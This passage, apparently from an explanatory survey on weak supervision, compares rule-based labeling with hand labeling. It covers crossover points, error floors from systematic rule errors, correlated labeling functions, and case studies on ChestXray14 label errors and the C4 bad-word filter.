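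They measured quality by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On average, models trained on rules scored within 1.75 points of models trained on all the hand labels, and 10.25 points above models trained on a tenth of those labels. For knees, the models trained on rules did better than those trained on all the hand labels. For chest X-rays and head scans, the two did not differ by a statistically significant amount. For seizures, the models trained on rules only matched those trained on a tenth of the labels.

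Dunnmon and colleagues put the average saving in clinicians' labeling time at 96%. However, they estimated the time for hand labeling instead of measuring it, using published figures for how long a specialist takes to read one case, such as 6 minutes 38 seconds for a head scan and 12 minutes 30 seconds for a recording of brain activity. At those speeds, labeling the full set of 4,000 head scans would take about 440 hours, and labeling 30,000 recordings would take 6,250 hours.

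As in the Snorkel team's earlier X-ray experiment, the rules searched reports that clinicians had written while treating patients, so experts had already done the difficult part, reading each image. A hand labeler could also work from the reports. If a clinician needed 10 seconds per report, which is a guess, labeling the 4,000 head scans would take about 11 hours, not much longer than the rules took. At 30 seconds each, it would take 33 hours. For 50,000 chest X-rays, even 10 seconds per report adds up to 139 hours, so the rules would still save a great deal of time. But the 96% saving comes from comparing rules applied to reports with people labeling from images, and a hospital without a stock of written reports could not expect the same saving.

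The table compares the designs of the six main studies.

| Study | Who | Task | What the rules were for | Labeling baseline | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngai and Yarowsky | 7 labelers and the best 6 of 17 rule writers, all students | Noun phrases | Finished system | Timed, with active learning | Labeling |
| Ratner and colleagues | 14 biomedical researchers | Married couples in news | Training an end model | Random samples of crowd labels | Rules on average, for 8 of 14 people |
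| Settles | 5 members of a research group | Sorting documents | Hints to a classifier | Same people, with and without active learning | Words and documents together, in 13 of 15 trials |
| Garrette and Baldridge | 2 linguistics students | Parts of speech | Training a tagger | Same people, tagging sentences | Word list for number of word-tag pairs, sentences for context |
| Dunnmon and colleagues | Clinicians | Four kinds of medical data | Training an end model | Estimated from published reading times | Rules on time, with similar quality on most tasks |
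| Li and colleagues | 36 people with computer science backgrounds | Positive or negative opinions | Labeling the data directly | Timed, with random assignment | Labeling over Snorkel on 370 reviews; DALL, a mixed tool, on 10,000 texts |

### Why do the two main studies disagree?

The end model probably isn't the main reason why rules won, though it is the most obvious explanation. The students' rules in 2000 had to do the whole task, while the Snorkel participants' rules only had to produce training data for a neural network that could generalize from it. But when Ratner and colleagues applied their own 11 rules to the marriage task, the rules' merged votes alone scored 57.4, slightly better than the end model's 54.2. The end model did help on the other three text tasks in the paper, and it may have helped the workshop participants too, if their rules left more gaps.

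The tasks were also very different. The most successful approach at the workshop was to list a few words that suggest two people are married and a few that suggest they aren't, and a short list can find many of the couples in the news. Noun phrases turn up in almost every sentence, and a rule list has to get each of them right, including the exceptions. Noun phrases also suit labeling, because marking one sentence takes about 20 seconds and gives the learning program several examples. In the same time, a crowd worker could answer two questions about whether a pair of people are married, and both answers would usually be no.

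The biggest difference may be how far labeling had progressed when time ran out. After three hours, the noun phrase models were nearly as good as the people who had labeled their data, so rules could add little. After the equivalent of seven hours, the marriage models scored about 21, while a model trained on the full set of crowd labels reached 54.2. The marriage models still needed more examples, and rules could supply thousands.

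If that is right, the Snorkel result depends on how much a model can learn from 2,500 labels. A modern pretrained model would probably learn much more from them than the 2017 network did. The rule writers' lead would then shrink or disappear unless their end model improved just as much.

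## How many expert labels is a set of rules worth?

If a pretrained model can learn a task from a small number of clean labels, rules add little. Researchers measure this with the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on them alone matches training that also uses weak labels. The rules improve the model until the number of clean labels reaches that point, after which they make no difference or do harm. Published estimates range from about 20 labels to well over 1,000, and much of the debate about weak supervision since 2023 has been over which end of that range is typical.

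### Reading a learning curve

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how rules affect a model that sorts customers' questions to an online bank into 77 categories. It compared a model trained only on clean labels with one trained first on weak labels from 209 keyword rules and then on the same clean labels.

| Clean labels | Accuracy from labels alone | Accuracy with rules as well |
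|---|---|---|
| 62 | 23.6% | 56.5% |
| 125 | 37.8% | 66.7% |
| 250 | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| 500 | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% |

With 62 labels, the first model cannot have been trained on an example of every category, and the rules more than double its accuracy. With 1,000 labels, or about 13 per category, the rules' lead shrinks to 1.6 points. The crossover point is above 1,000 labels, but there were no more clean labels to test with.

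The model reaches 75.2% either with rules and 250 labels or with 500 labels and no rules, so at that point the rules save the team 250 labels. Estimating between the rows gives savings of roughly 190 to 350 labels elsewhere on the curve. The crossover point doesn't mean the rules are worth more than 1,000 labels, because it shows how long rules keep helping, not how many labels they replace.

The savings are also far smaller than the earlier arithmetic on random errors would suggest. The rules cover 58% of about 9,000 training questions, which gives about 5,200 weak labels, and they are right 81% of the time. The discount formula would value these labels at about 2,000 clean ones, but on this curve, replacing one clean label took about 21 weak labels. The comparison is rough because the formula is for yes-or-no tasks.

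### The case that ten labels per category are enough

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers were greatly overestimating the benefits of weak supervision. They used eight datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. Four are for classifying news articles, reviews or questions, two are for identifying relations between things mentioned in a sentence, and two are for finding the names of people, places and so on. The end model was always RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model already trained on about 100 billion words.

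Zhu and colleagues first asked whether weak supervision works without any clean labels. Training a model requires choosing settings, such as how fast it learns and when training stops. When they used clean labels to choose these settings, all five training methods they tested produced models more accurate than the rules' merged votes. The models barely improved on the votes when the settings were chosen with weak labels or at random.

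The stopping time helps explain why. Early in training, a pretrained model picks up general patterns in the language, and its answers are often better than the weak labels it learns from. If training continues, the model starts to reproduce the rules' mistakes. A team needs some correct answers to see when this happens, because a model that copies the mistakes seems to keep improving when the team checks it against weak labels.

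A project that has clean labels for choosing settings could also train on them. Zhu and colleagues compared training on clean labels with COSINE, one of the strongest weak supervision methods, using the same number of clean labels for each. COSINE did better with fewer than five labels per category. With ten per category, training on the clean labels did better on three of the four sorting tasks. On the two relation tasks, it often needed 10 to 20 per category to do better. For sorting reviews into positive and negative, ten per category means 20 labels in total.

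The number of labels needed varied more for finding names. Fifty labeled sentences were enough to beat COSINE on a collection with four kinds of names, but it took 400 on OntoNotes, which has 18 kinds. Those 400 equal only 0.3% of the number of sentences with weak labels. But a sentence can contain several names, so it takes longer to label than a movie review. At the 20 seconds per sentence that students needed to mark noun phrases in Ngai and Yarowsky's study, labeling 400 sentences would take a little over two hours.

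This comparison puts the rules at a disadvantage because COSINE used its clean labels only to choose settings. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried training on weak labels first and clean labels afterwards, as in the table above. With five clean labels per category, this often helped a lot, for example raising accuracy from 63% to 84% on a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. With 50 per category, or 500 sentences for the name tasks, it added less than one percentage point on six of the eight collections.

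The 96,000 news articles mentioned earlier are one of those six. At 10 seconds each, 200 clean labels take 33 minutes. A model trained on them scored 88.0%, and adding the roughly 66,000 weak labels from the rules raised this only to 88.2%.

Rules did keep helping on SemEval, a collection of sentences about relations such as cause and effect. They raised the score from about 86% to 91% even with the largest number of clean labels tested. The average SemEval rule is right 98% of the time, far more often than the average rule in the other collections. But SemEval is the small collection mentioned earlier, and labeling all of it by hand might take less time than writing its 164 rules.

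### The reply: harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiments on the six sorting and relation tasks and got similar results, with the crossover point below 200 labels on four of the six. They objected that most of the benchmark tasks have only a few categories, with similar numbers of examples in each, and require little expertise. People who turn to weak supervision often have harder problems, so Zhang and colleagues assembled a new benchmark with more categories, rarer categories or specialist content.

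Besides the bank questions, its tasks include sorting Amazon reviews into 31 product categories, where the crossover point again lies beyond 1,000 labels. The rules made little difference long before that point, though. With about 1,450 clean labels they added 0.7 points, and with 5,805 they added 0.2, so the exact crossover point has little practical importance.

The strongest result for rules comes from contracts. The task is to find terms of service that may be unfair to consumers under European Union law and sort them into eight kinds of unfairness. More than 90% of the sentences are harmless, so a random sample of 200 contains fewer than 20 unfair terms, about two or three of each kind. A law graduate student on the team wrote the rules after looking at only 24 labeled examples. With 200 clean labels, the rules raised the average F1 across categories from 34.7 to 58.2, and training without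 rules had still not caught up when the labels ran out. Accuracy was almost the same with rules (91.4%) as without (91.3%), but it is a poor measure when one answer is so common.

The benefit also depended on how the team combined the rules' votes. A majority vote gave the 58.2, and Snorkel's label model gave 55.7. Another label model, FlyingSquid, gave 35.2, hardly better than using no rules.

The next table does the same for one point on each task's curve. Where no published result matches exactly, the number of labels needed without rules is an estimate between two published results. Scores are accuracies, except for the contract terms, which are scored by average F1.

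| Task | Clean labels used with rules | Score | Clean labels needed without rules | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions | 250 | 75.2 | 500 | 250 |
| Amazon reviews | 363 | 68.5 | about 580 | about 220 |
| Chemical-protein relations | 200 | 68.5 | 400 | 200 |
| Voice commands in English | 127 | 81.1 | about 235 | about 110 |
| Unfair contract terms | 50 | 34.5 | 200 | 150 |

The contract figure is the least certain because scores with 50 labels varied widely from run to run. Even so, the savings are similar across very different tasks, at about 100 to 250 labels. The crossover points are at or above 1,000 labels on every task except the contract terms, which had only 200 labels to test.

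### Better rules and borrowed rules

The chemical-protein task, ChemProt, shows the effect of some extra work on the rules. The task is to classify sentences from medical abstracts by which of ten relations between a chemical and a protein they describe. The original keyword rules were crude. One was meant to match "not" but also matched "notable". Another searched for "induce", which was too general to identify any one relation.

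Zhang and colleagues put spaces around such keywords, dropped the least accurate rules and adjusted seven rules to use the distance between the chemical and the protein. They also took advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. Coverage on the test set fell from 86% to 81%, but precision rose from 55% to 63%. The crossover point, measured by F1, moved from about 800 labels to about 1,600.

The gain in accuracy was smaller. The model scored 77.8% with the new rules and 803 clean labels, and 77.3% with the labels alone, a difference well within the variation between runs. A team that cares mostly about the common relations would have little reason to keep the rules beyond 800 labels. F1 can give the rare relations more weight, and a few good rules can help a lot with a relation that seldom appears in a random sample.

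Rules can also be worth more when a team reuses them. Zhang and colleagues had English rules that sort voice assistant commands into 18 categories, and they wanted models for Chinese and Japanese. They machine-translated unlabeled Chinese and Japanese commands into English, ran the rules on the translations and attached the resulting labels to the original text. They wrote no new rules, and the crossover points for both languages were above 1,000 labels.

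For Norwegian, they assumed that even unlabeled text was scarce and kept only a fifth of it. They replaced the rest with weakly labeled English commands translated into Norwegian, and the crossover point was above 1,500. This fits a caveat from Zhu and colleagues, who had tested only English and expected rules to help more in languages without a strong pretrained model.

The test was favorable to the rules, however, because the collection contains the same commands in every language. The English rules were applied to translations of commands much like those their writers had seen. Real users in Tokyo may ask a voice assistant for different things than users in Chicago, and rules written for Chicago would miss those requests.

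The same rules also remained useful when the categories changed. When Zhang and colleagues split the 18 categories into 60, they kept the old rules and picked one of the matching narrower categories at random. Many of the resulting labels must have been wrong, but the crossover point was still above 500.

### Why the crossover point moves

Xu and colleagues derive a formula that explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that a model trained on n clean labels has an error of

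α/n^β + ε,

where ε is the error that no amount of data can remove, α reflects how hard the task is to learn and β how quickly more labels help. A model trained on a very large number of weak labels has an error of δ + ε, where δ is the extra error it picks up from systematic mistakes. The two are equal when the number of clean labels is

n* = (α/δ)^(1/β).

If error falls with the square root of the number of labels, β is one half. Either halving the damage from the rules' mistakes or doubling the difficulty of the task then quadruples the crossover point.

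The benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' study combine a low α with a fairly high δ. A pretrained model needs few examples to tell a good movie review from a bad one, and the rules are often wrong. The bank questions have a higher α because they fall into 77 categories and the model has to see examples of each. Ten labels per category would come to 770, not far from the 1,000 at which the two curves nearly meet, so the two teams disagree less on this task than their papers' titles suggest. The ChemProt rewrite lowered δ without changing the task.

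Better training methods can lower δ only so far. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, tried many ways of discarding, correcting and supplementing weak labels. Their best combination reached 60% accuracy on ChemProt with the original rules, compared with 89% from clean labels for the whole training set. Most of that gap comes from what the rules get wrong, and only better rules or some clean labels can close it.

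### From labels to hours

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how long the rules took to write, so we can't tell from their results whether rules save time. The results do show how much labeling time the rules could replace.

| Clean labels | What the number represents | At 10 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ten per category for positive and negative reviews | 3 minutes | 1.7 hours |
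| 150 | Savings on unfair contract terms | 25 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 250 | Savings on bank questions | 42 minutes | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | Lower limit of the crossover point for bank questions and Amazon reviews | 2.8 hours | 83 hours |
| 1,600 | Crossover point for ChemProt with the new rules | 4.4 hours | 133 hours |

An expert who can judge each example quickly could reach even a crossover point of 1,000 labels in an afternoon. At five minutes per label, it would take two full weeks, and many projects will never get that much of a specialist's time. Rules would improve the models in those projects, which stay below the crossover point. Whether the improvement justifies the time spent on rules depends on how many labels the rules save, which is a smaller number than the crossover point.

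Participants in the Snorkel workshop took about 15 minutes per rule. At that pace, the 209 bank rules would take 52 hours to write and save 250 labels, so they would save time only if each label took more than 12 minutes. Keyword rules are probably much quicker to write, but even at one minute each, the bank rules would save time only if each label took more than 50 seconds, which is a long time to spend deciding what a bank customer wants. The original ChemProt set had only 26 rules, which would take six and a half hours at the workshop's pace. If the rewritten set took about as long, it would save time if each label took more than roughly two minutes.

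These estimates leave out the clean labels that researchers read while writing the rules. They had about 250 labeled examples to study for the bank questions, the Amazon reviews, the voice commands and the ChemProt rewrite. A team that uses such examples only for writing rules saves about as many labels as it used. It does much better if it also trains the model on them afterwards. The contract rules needed only 24 examples, which is another reason they are the best evidence that rules can save an expert's time.

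It is also unclear how well busy professionals would write rules. Li and colleagues at the University of Washington wrote the rules for the bank questions and voice commands, and Zhang and colleagues wrote or revised the others. All of them are weak supervision researchers. The beginners at the Snorkel workshop scored well below the organizers, so a typical specialist's first set of rules may be worth far fewer labels. Zhu and colleagues also share Ngai and Yarowsky's concern that people who can write rules are scarcer and cost more than people who can only label. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write rules, and these were generally less precise than the researchers' rules.

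### Do the numbers hold for larger models?

RoBERTa and its relatives are tiny by current standards, and a model with more knowledge of the world should need fewer labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this by training larger models on labels bought with a fixed budget, which could be spent on good labels or on weak labels at a tenth of the price. The weak labels came from small language models, not from rules.

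With Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, it was best to buy only weak labels when the budget was worth up to 64 good ones, both kinds at 256 to 512, and only good ones from about 1,024. Model size mattered a great deal on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. 256 good labels brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, while even 1,024 were not reliably enough for the 8-billion version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, the smallest number that OpenAI's training service accepted, and weak labels were not worth buying for that model at any budget tested.

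Exam questions are an extreme case because the model has already learned most of the answers, and the labels only have to show it the task. An expert's own definition of an unfair contract term or a reportable side effect may not match anything the model has read. GPT-4o did well on the Amazon reviews without any training but poorly on the contract terms and on ChemProt. Zhang and colleagues also found that switching ChemProt to a language model trained on scientific text raised the crossover point, so a more suitable end model doesn't always favor labels. Today's models are much stronger than all of these, and the crossover point has probably fallen furthest on tasks that need general knowledge.

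Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with expert-written rules and a current model. The closest studies from 2026 use AI models as the source of weak labels. Xu and colleagues had BiomedCLIP, a medical image model, label images by matching them to short descriptions, then trained smaller image classifiers on a mix of those labels and experts' labels. The crossover point was 20 to 50 expert labels for photographs of skin lesions, about 100 for tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. At five minutes per label, that is about two to 42 hours of work.

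Past the crossover point, adding weak labels made the model worse. With 10 expert labels for the tissue samples, adding 50,000 weak ones raised ROC-AUC from 57.9 to 84.6. With 5,000 expert labels, the same addition lowered it from 97.0 to 87.4. Zhang and colleagues' rules hardly ever lowered a score, probably because their models trained on the clean labels last and could correct some of the rules' mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' setup, the weak labels outnumbered the expert ones throughout training, so their errors kept affecting the model.

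Categories within a task can also have very different crossover points, which a single figure for the task would hide. For pneumonia, weak labels still helped at 5,000 expert labels, the most that Xu and colleagues tested. For normal X-rays, weak labels had stopped helping by 50 expert labels, because BiomedCLIP ranked those images worse than chance. Rules, too, could easily be excellent for one category and harmful for another.

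Two other studies give a rough idea of how labels from language models compare with human ones. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels with classifiers trained on 11,451 labels from a language model, more than seven times as many. The classifiers trained on human labels scored 1.1 to 2.3 F1 points higher. At 10 seconds each, the human labels would take about four hours, while the machine labels cost less than 70 cents in total. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which matched company reports to accounting rules, 4,930 examples on which three language models agreed worked about as well as 1,616 that people had checked, although the test was too small to rule out a sizable difference either way.

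In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), weak labels from a language model added nothing. The task was to match software flaws to the methods attackers use to exploit them. A classifier trained on fewer than 1,000 expert-labeled flaws agreed with the experts slightly more often than the language model did (0.407 versus 0.392). By Xu and colleagues' formula, the project was already past its crossover point. Adding the language model's labels diluted the rare techniques the team most wanted to improve, while each additional batch of expert labels still raised the classifier's scores.

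## What happens to the training data when a rule is wrong?

Once a model has enough clean labels, adding weak labels produced by rules can make it worse, because a wrong rule produces the same kind of error repeatedly. A rule that mislabels 5% of examples makes 1,000 errors in a set of 20,000 and 50,000 in a set of a million. These errors share a pattern, which the model learns more firmly as the number of examples grows. The error rate doesn't show this problem because it is the same in both sets.

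Suppose 5% of a news collection is about the Boston in Lincolnshire. The keyword rule from earlier labels all of those articles "United States" and gets everything else right. A careless person who mislabels a random 5% of the collection makes just as many errors, but they are spread across all the articles.

| Size of the collection | Articles about the English Boston | The careless person's errors on them | The rule's errors on them |
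|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The careless person labels 95% of these articles correctly, so a model can learn from those labels that "Lincolnshire" goes with the United Kingdom, and a larger collection makes this easier. The rule mislabels every article about the town, so the larger collection only gives the model fifty times as many examples of the mistake.

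### The error floor

Given enough data, a flexible classifier learns to give each kind of example its most common label. With two possible labels, let e(x) be the share of wrong labels among examples of kind x. If e(x) is below one half, most of the labels are right, and the model eventually gets that kind of example right. If e(x) is above one half, the model learns the wrong answer. As the training set grows, the model's error rate therefore approaches

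error floor = the share of examples with e(x) > 1/2.

The careless person's e(x) is 0.05 for every article, so the floor is zero despite the 50,000 wrong labels. The rule's e(x) is 1 for articles about the English Boston and 0 for the rest, so its floor is 5%. Another million articles would not change either floor. Under the (1 − 2e)² discount for random errors, both sets of labels would be worth 81% as much as clean ones.

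The floor can even be higher than the share of wrong labels. If rules mislabel 60% of one kind of example that makes up 10% of the data, and label everything else correctly, only 6% of all labels are wrong, but the model ends up wrong on the full 10%. The floor can't be more than twice the overall share of wrong labels, because the model learns the wrong answer only where at least half the labels are wrong.

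Proofs that learning from noisy labels works usually exclude such cases. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires a noisy label to be informative about the true one for every kind of example, not just agree with it on average. One model that Diochnos describes lets the error rate vary between regions of the data, but the rate usually has to stay below one half in each region. The Boston rule violates both conditions.

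The floor also depends on which examples the model treats as the same kind. A keyword rule always gives the same text the same label, so for any single article, e(x) is either 0 or 1. A model that learned every article separately would copy the rules exactly, and its error rate on articles like these would match theirs. Real models group similar articles together, which can help. Suppose a new rule labels articles containing "Lincolnshire" as British, and this corrects 60% of the articles about the English town. A model that treats all of those articles alike will learn the majority label and get every one right, but a model that distinguishes articles with the word from those without it will keep getting the other 40% wrong.

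### When rules make the same mistakes

A majority vote among several rules can correct individual rules' errors, but only if the rules err on different examples. Suppose three rules vote yes or no on every example, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the examples and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the rules always err on the same examples, a majority vote is right 80% of the time, no better than one rule alone.

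Because it estimates accuracy from agreement, a label model that assumes independence overrates such rules, as in the Snorkel team's example of five identical ones. It expects two rules with accuracies a and b to agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which is 68% for two rules that are each 80% accurate. Rules that err together agree all the time, and if they are better than chance, the formula can only explain this by making them perfect.

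| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each rule | 80% | 80% |
| How often two rules agree | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy that the label model infers | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 89.6% | 80% |

Adding a better rule doesn't help. A fourth rule that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the other three, agrees with them on 74% of the examples. Since the label model estimates that those three are perfect, it estimates the new rule's accuracy at 74% and uses their label whenever the new rule disagrees. The merged labels stay at 80% accuracy, although the fourth rule alone would give 90%.

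Software that looks for correlated rules can flag the three rules as suspicious, but it can't confirm this from the votes alone, because three perfect rules would produce exactly the same votes. Somebody has to know that the rules came from the same word list, or check some examples by hand.

It is safer to base the rules on different kinds of evidence from the start. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) did this to look for errors in BIRD, a benchmark in which people wrote database queries to answer plain-English questions. Four language models also wrote a query for each question, and 44 labeling functions voted on whether the human query was right. Some compared the queries' results, and others compared their structure. A smaller group checked the human query against the question's wording, for example whether "how many" led to a count. One more function summarized the other votes.

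The votes of two rules based on the same kind of evidence had an average correlation of 0.567, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For rules based on different kinds of evidence, the average was 0.081. Low correlation alone doesn't show that rules are useful, because useless rules have uncorrelated votes too. If both answers were equally common, two rules that were each 80% accurate and made errors independently would have a correlation of 0.36, because both would usually vote for the right answer. The figure of 0.081 therefore suggests that many of the pairs include a weak rule.

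Tests with some of the rules removed support this. On 298 questions, the full system detected wrong answers with an F1 of 91.9. It scored 88.8 with only the rules about how queries were built and 87.1 with only the rules about results. The rules about wording alone scored 60.5, worse than flagging every answer as wrong (71.6). But removing them from the full system lowered its score by 1.7 points, so even weak rules can improve detection if they use different evidence from the other rules.

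SALUS did worst where all its evidence had the same flaw. It caught only four of the seven human answers that were wrong because of inconsistencies in the database. All four language models had queried the same inconsistent tables, so there was often no disagreement to detect.

### Are rule errors worse than random ones?

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) made the cleanest comparison in *NoiseBench*, using the same sentences with different errors. They trained a model to find names of people, places and organizations in about 4,900 news sentences, using labels from several sources. For each source, they also made a version of the clean labels with random errors at about that source's error rate.

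| Source of the labels | Error rate of the labels | F1 of the model | F1 with random errors at a similar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0% | 94.0 | – |
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.8 |
| Lookups in databases and name lists | 31.3% | 70.8 | 90.0 |
| Crowd workers | 36.6% | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Majority vote of 16 rules and other weak sources | 40.4% | 65.9 | 91.7 |

The rules' errors lowered the model's score by 28 points, while a slightly larger number of random errors lowered it by about two. The model trained on the rules' labels found 89% of the people in the test sentences but only 35% of the organizations. When trained on clean labels, it found 95% of the organizations.

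To find out why, Merdjanovska and colleagues also simulated errors that matched the rate of each type of mistake the rules made, but not the individual mistakes. If the rules labeled organizations as places at a certain rate, the simulation did so at the same rate, but on randomly chosen words. The resulting model scored 63.1, slightly worse than with the real errors. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from repeatedly mistaking one category for another, even when the errors aren't tied to particular words.

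Stopping the training early didn't help much either. The model copied real errors from the beginning, whereas with simulated errors it learned general patterns first, as in *Weaker Than You Think*. Even when Merdjanovska and colleagues used the test answers to choose when to stop, the score for the rules' labels rose only from 65.9 to 67.0.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) found a smaller gap with a model that answers multiple-choice questions about messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They changed 548 of its 2,818 training labels. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points when they changed the labels to random wrong options, and by 7.4 when they changed each to one fixed option that is easily confused with the correct one. Each figure comes from a single training run on artificial messages. Khan and Misri also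 used the test set to decide which options were easily confused, so the gap may be somewhat too large.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with the same lead author as *Weaker Than You Think*, reported a larger gap. In one test, BERT, a 2018 language model, was trained to sort English news articles into four categories. With 70% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. The other test used news in Hausa, a West African language, with topic labels assigned by rules based on word lists. For instance, one rule assigned the label "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital. About half of the labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35 points lower than with clean labels.

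A model can learn from labels that are 70% wrong if the errors are spread evenly across the wrong categories. With four categories, 30% of the articles in each category still have the right label, and each wrong label has only about 23%. The error floor depends only on whether the right label is the most common one, and here it still is. A word list can instead send most of the articles on one topic to the same wrong category, which makes the wrong label the most common one for that topic.

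The Hausa comparison is less well controlled than NoiseBench because it had about 2,000 training texts, against 108,000 English articles, and used a multilingual version of BERT. But Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with each training label. Random errors stood out because the model kept predicting a different label. Rule errors were much harder to tell from correct labels because the model was learning both at a similar rate.

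Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models, which learn from ratings to score a language model's answers. Shifting the ratings systematically had little effect on the models' performance, while random errors made it steadily worse. This is probably because a reward model mainly has to rank answers, and a shift that affects all of them equally, such as an extra point for each, doesn't change their order. However, a rule that adds a point only to long answers is harmful because it can place them above better short ones.

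End models can also correct some of their rules' mistakes. In WRENCH results that Stephan and colleagues reprint, a RoBERTa model trained on the rules' majority votes was more accurate than those votes on film reviews (85.8% against 71.0%) and Yelp reviews (89.9% against 70.2%). Only part of the gain comes from reviews that no rule covers, where the majority vote is a random guess. The rules cover 88% of the film reviews, so if the test set is similar, the majority vote is right on about 74% of the covered reviews. Even if RoBERTa got every uncovered review right, it would have to be right on 84% of the covered ones to reach its score.

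If most reviews that resemble a mislabeled one have the right label, the model can learn the right label from them, but that doesn't always happen. On news articles, RoBERTa scored 86.9% and the votes 63.8%, but by the same calculation, better guesses on uncovered articles could account for the whole gain. When finding married couples, the model had an F1 of 18.0, lower than the 20.8 of the votes it learned from. *Weaker Than You Think* showed that most of these corrections also depend on having some clean labels for choosing settings.

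### Chest X-rays: the word "emphysema"

ChestXray14, which the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its makers labeled the X-rays with rules that searched the radiologists' reports for keywords and for phrases that rule out a disease. According to their documentation, the labels should be more than 90% accurate.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked the labels against the images. He looked at 50 X-rays for each label and counted the label as correct if the finding was at all plausible. He also scored the labels by a stricter standard, closer to normal clinical practice.

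| Label | Precision reported by the dataset's makers | Precision on the images, lenient | Precision on the images, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | – | 14% | 10% |

Emphysema usually means a lung disease, but radiologists also write "subcutaneous emphysema" for air trapped under the skin. In 86% of the cases labeled emphysema, the X-ray showed air under the skin. With one reviewer and 50 images per label, this figure could be off by 10 points or more, but the error rate would still be far above one half. A model trained on these labels will learn to detect the wrong condition, and more X-rays labeled by the same rule will only reinforce the error.

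The pneumothorax label has a less obvious problem. Its precision is 90% overall but only 60% among X-rays without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains appear in 80% of the correct cases, and many of those lungs no longer look collapsed. A model can score well by detecting the drain, but the patients who most need a diagnosis are those without a drain.

The other labels were often wrong even though they matched the reports. The makers measured the rules' precision by comparing their output with text reports from a different collection, and the rules did well by that standard. But reports can omit some of what an X-ray shows. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last image, or leave out a finding that doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

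*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from MIMIC-CXR, another large collection. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 X-rays and found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them. The labels that software had extracted from the original reports marked only 14 of those 1,080 as positive. In 55 of the 1,066 misses, the report explicitly said that the heart was not enlarged. In the other 1,011 (95%), the report didn't mention an enlarged heart, and the comparison counted that as a negative label.

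Of the few positive labels, 87.5% were correct, so checking only those would have missed the problem. The labels for fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung tissue agreed better with the radiologists, perhaps because doctors are more likely to mention findings that need attention. A rule that assigned no label when the report didn't mention a finding would have avoided most of the errors but produced far fewer negative labels.

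Testing can hide all of these problems if the test labels come from the same rules, because a model that has learned to spot trapped air or chest drains is marked correct for doing so. Oakden-Rayner therefore recommends a separate test set that experts have labeled from the images.

### C4: a list of forbidden words

C4 is a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google researchers built to train language models. One rule, intended to remove offensive language, dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. It may work well there because a suggestion is only a few words long, but a web page can contain one of the words for many reasons.

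*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the collection without this rule and compared the two versions. The rule had removed about 30 million pages, which made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a forbidden word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also inspected 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. So the rule correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

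The errors affected some groups of writers more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model that estimates which variety of English a text is in, and calculated that the rule had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so it may be less reliable on web pages. The rule was not the main reason African American English is so rare in C4. That dialect makes up 0.07% of the final collection and, by these figures, would have made up only about 0.11% without the rule.

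Wrongly deleting a page is harder for a model to recover from than a wrong label. A mislabeled article is still in the training set, where similar articles with correct labels can outweigh it. The model learns nothing from a deleted page, and a single forbidden word was enough to delete one, whatever else it contained.

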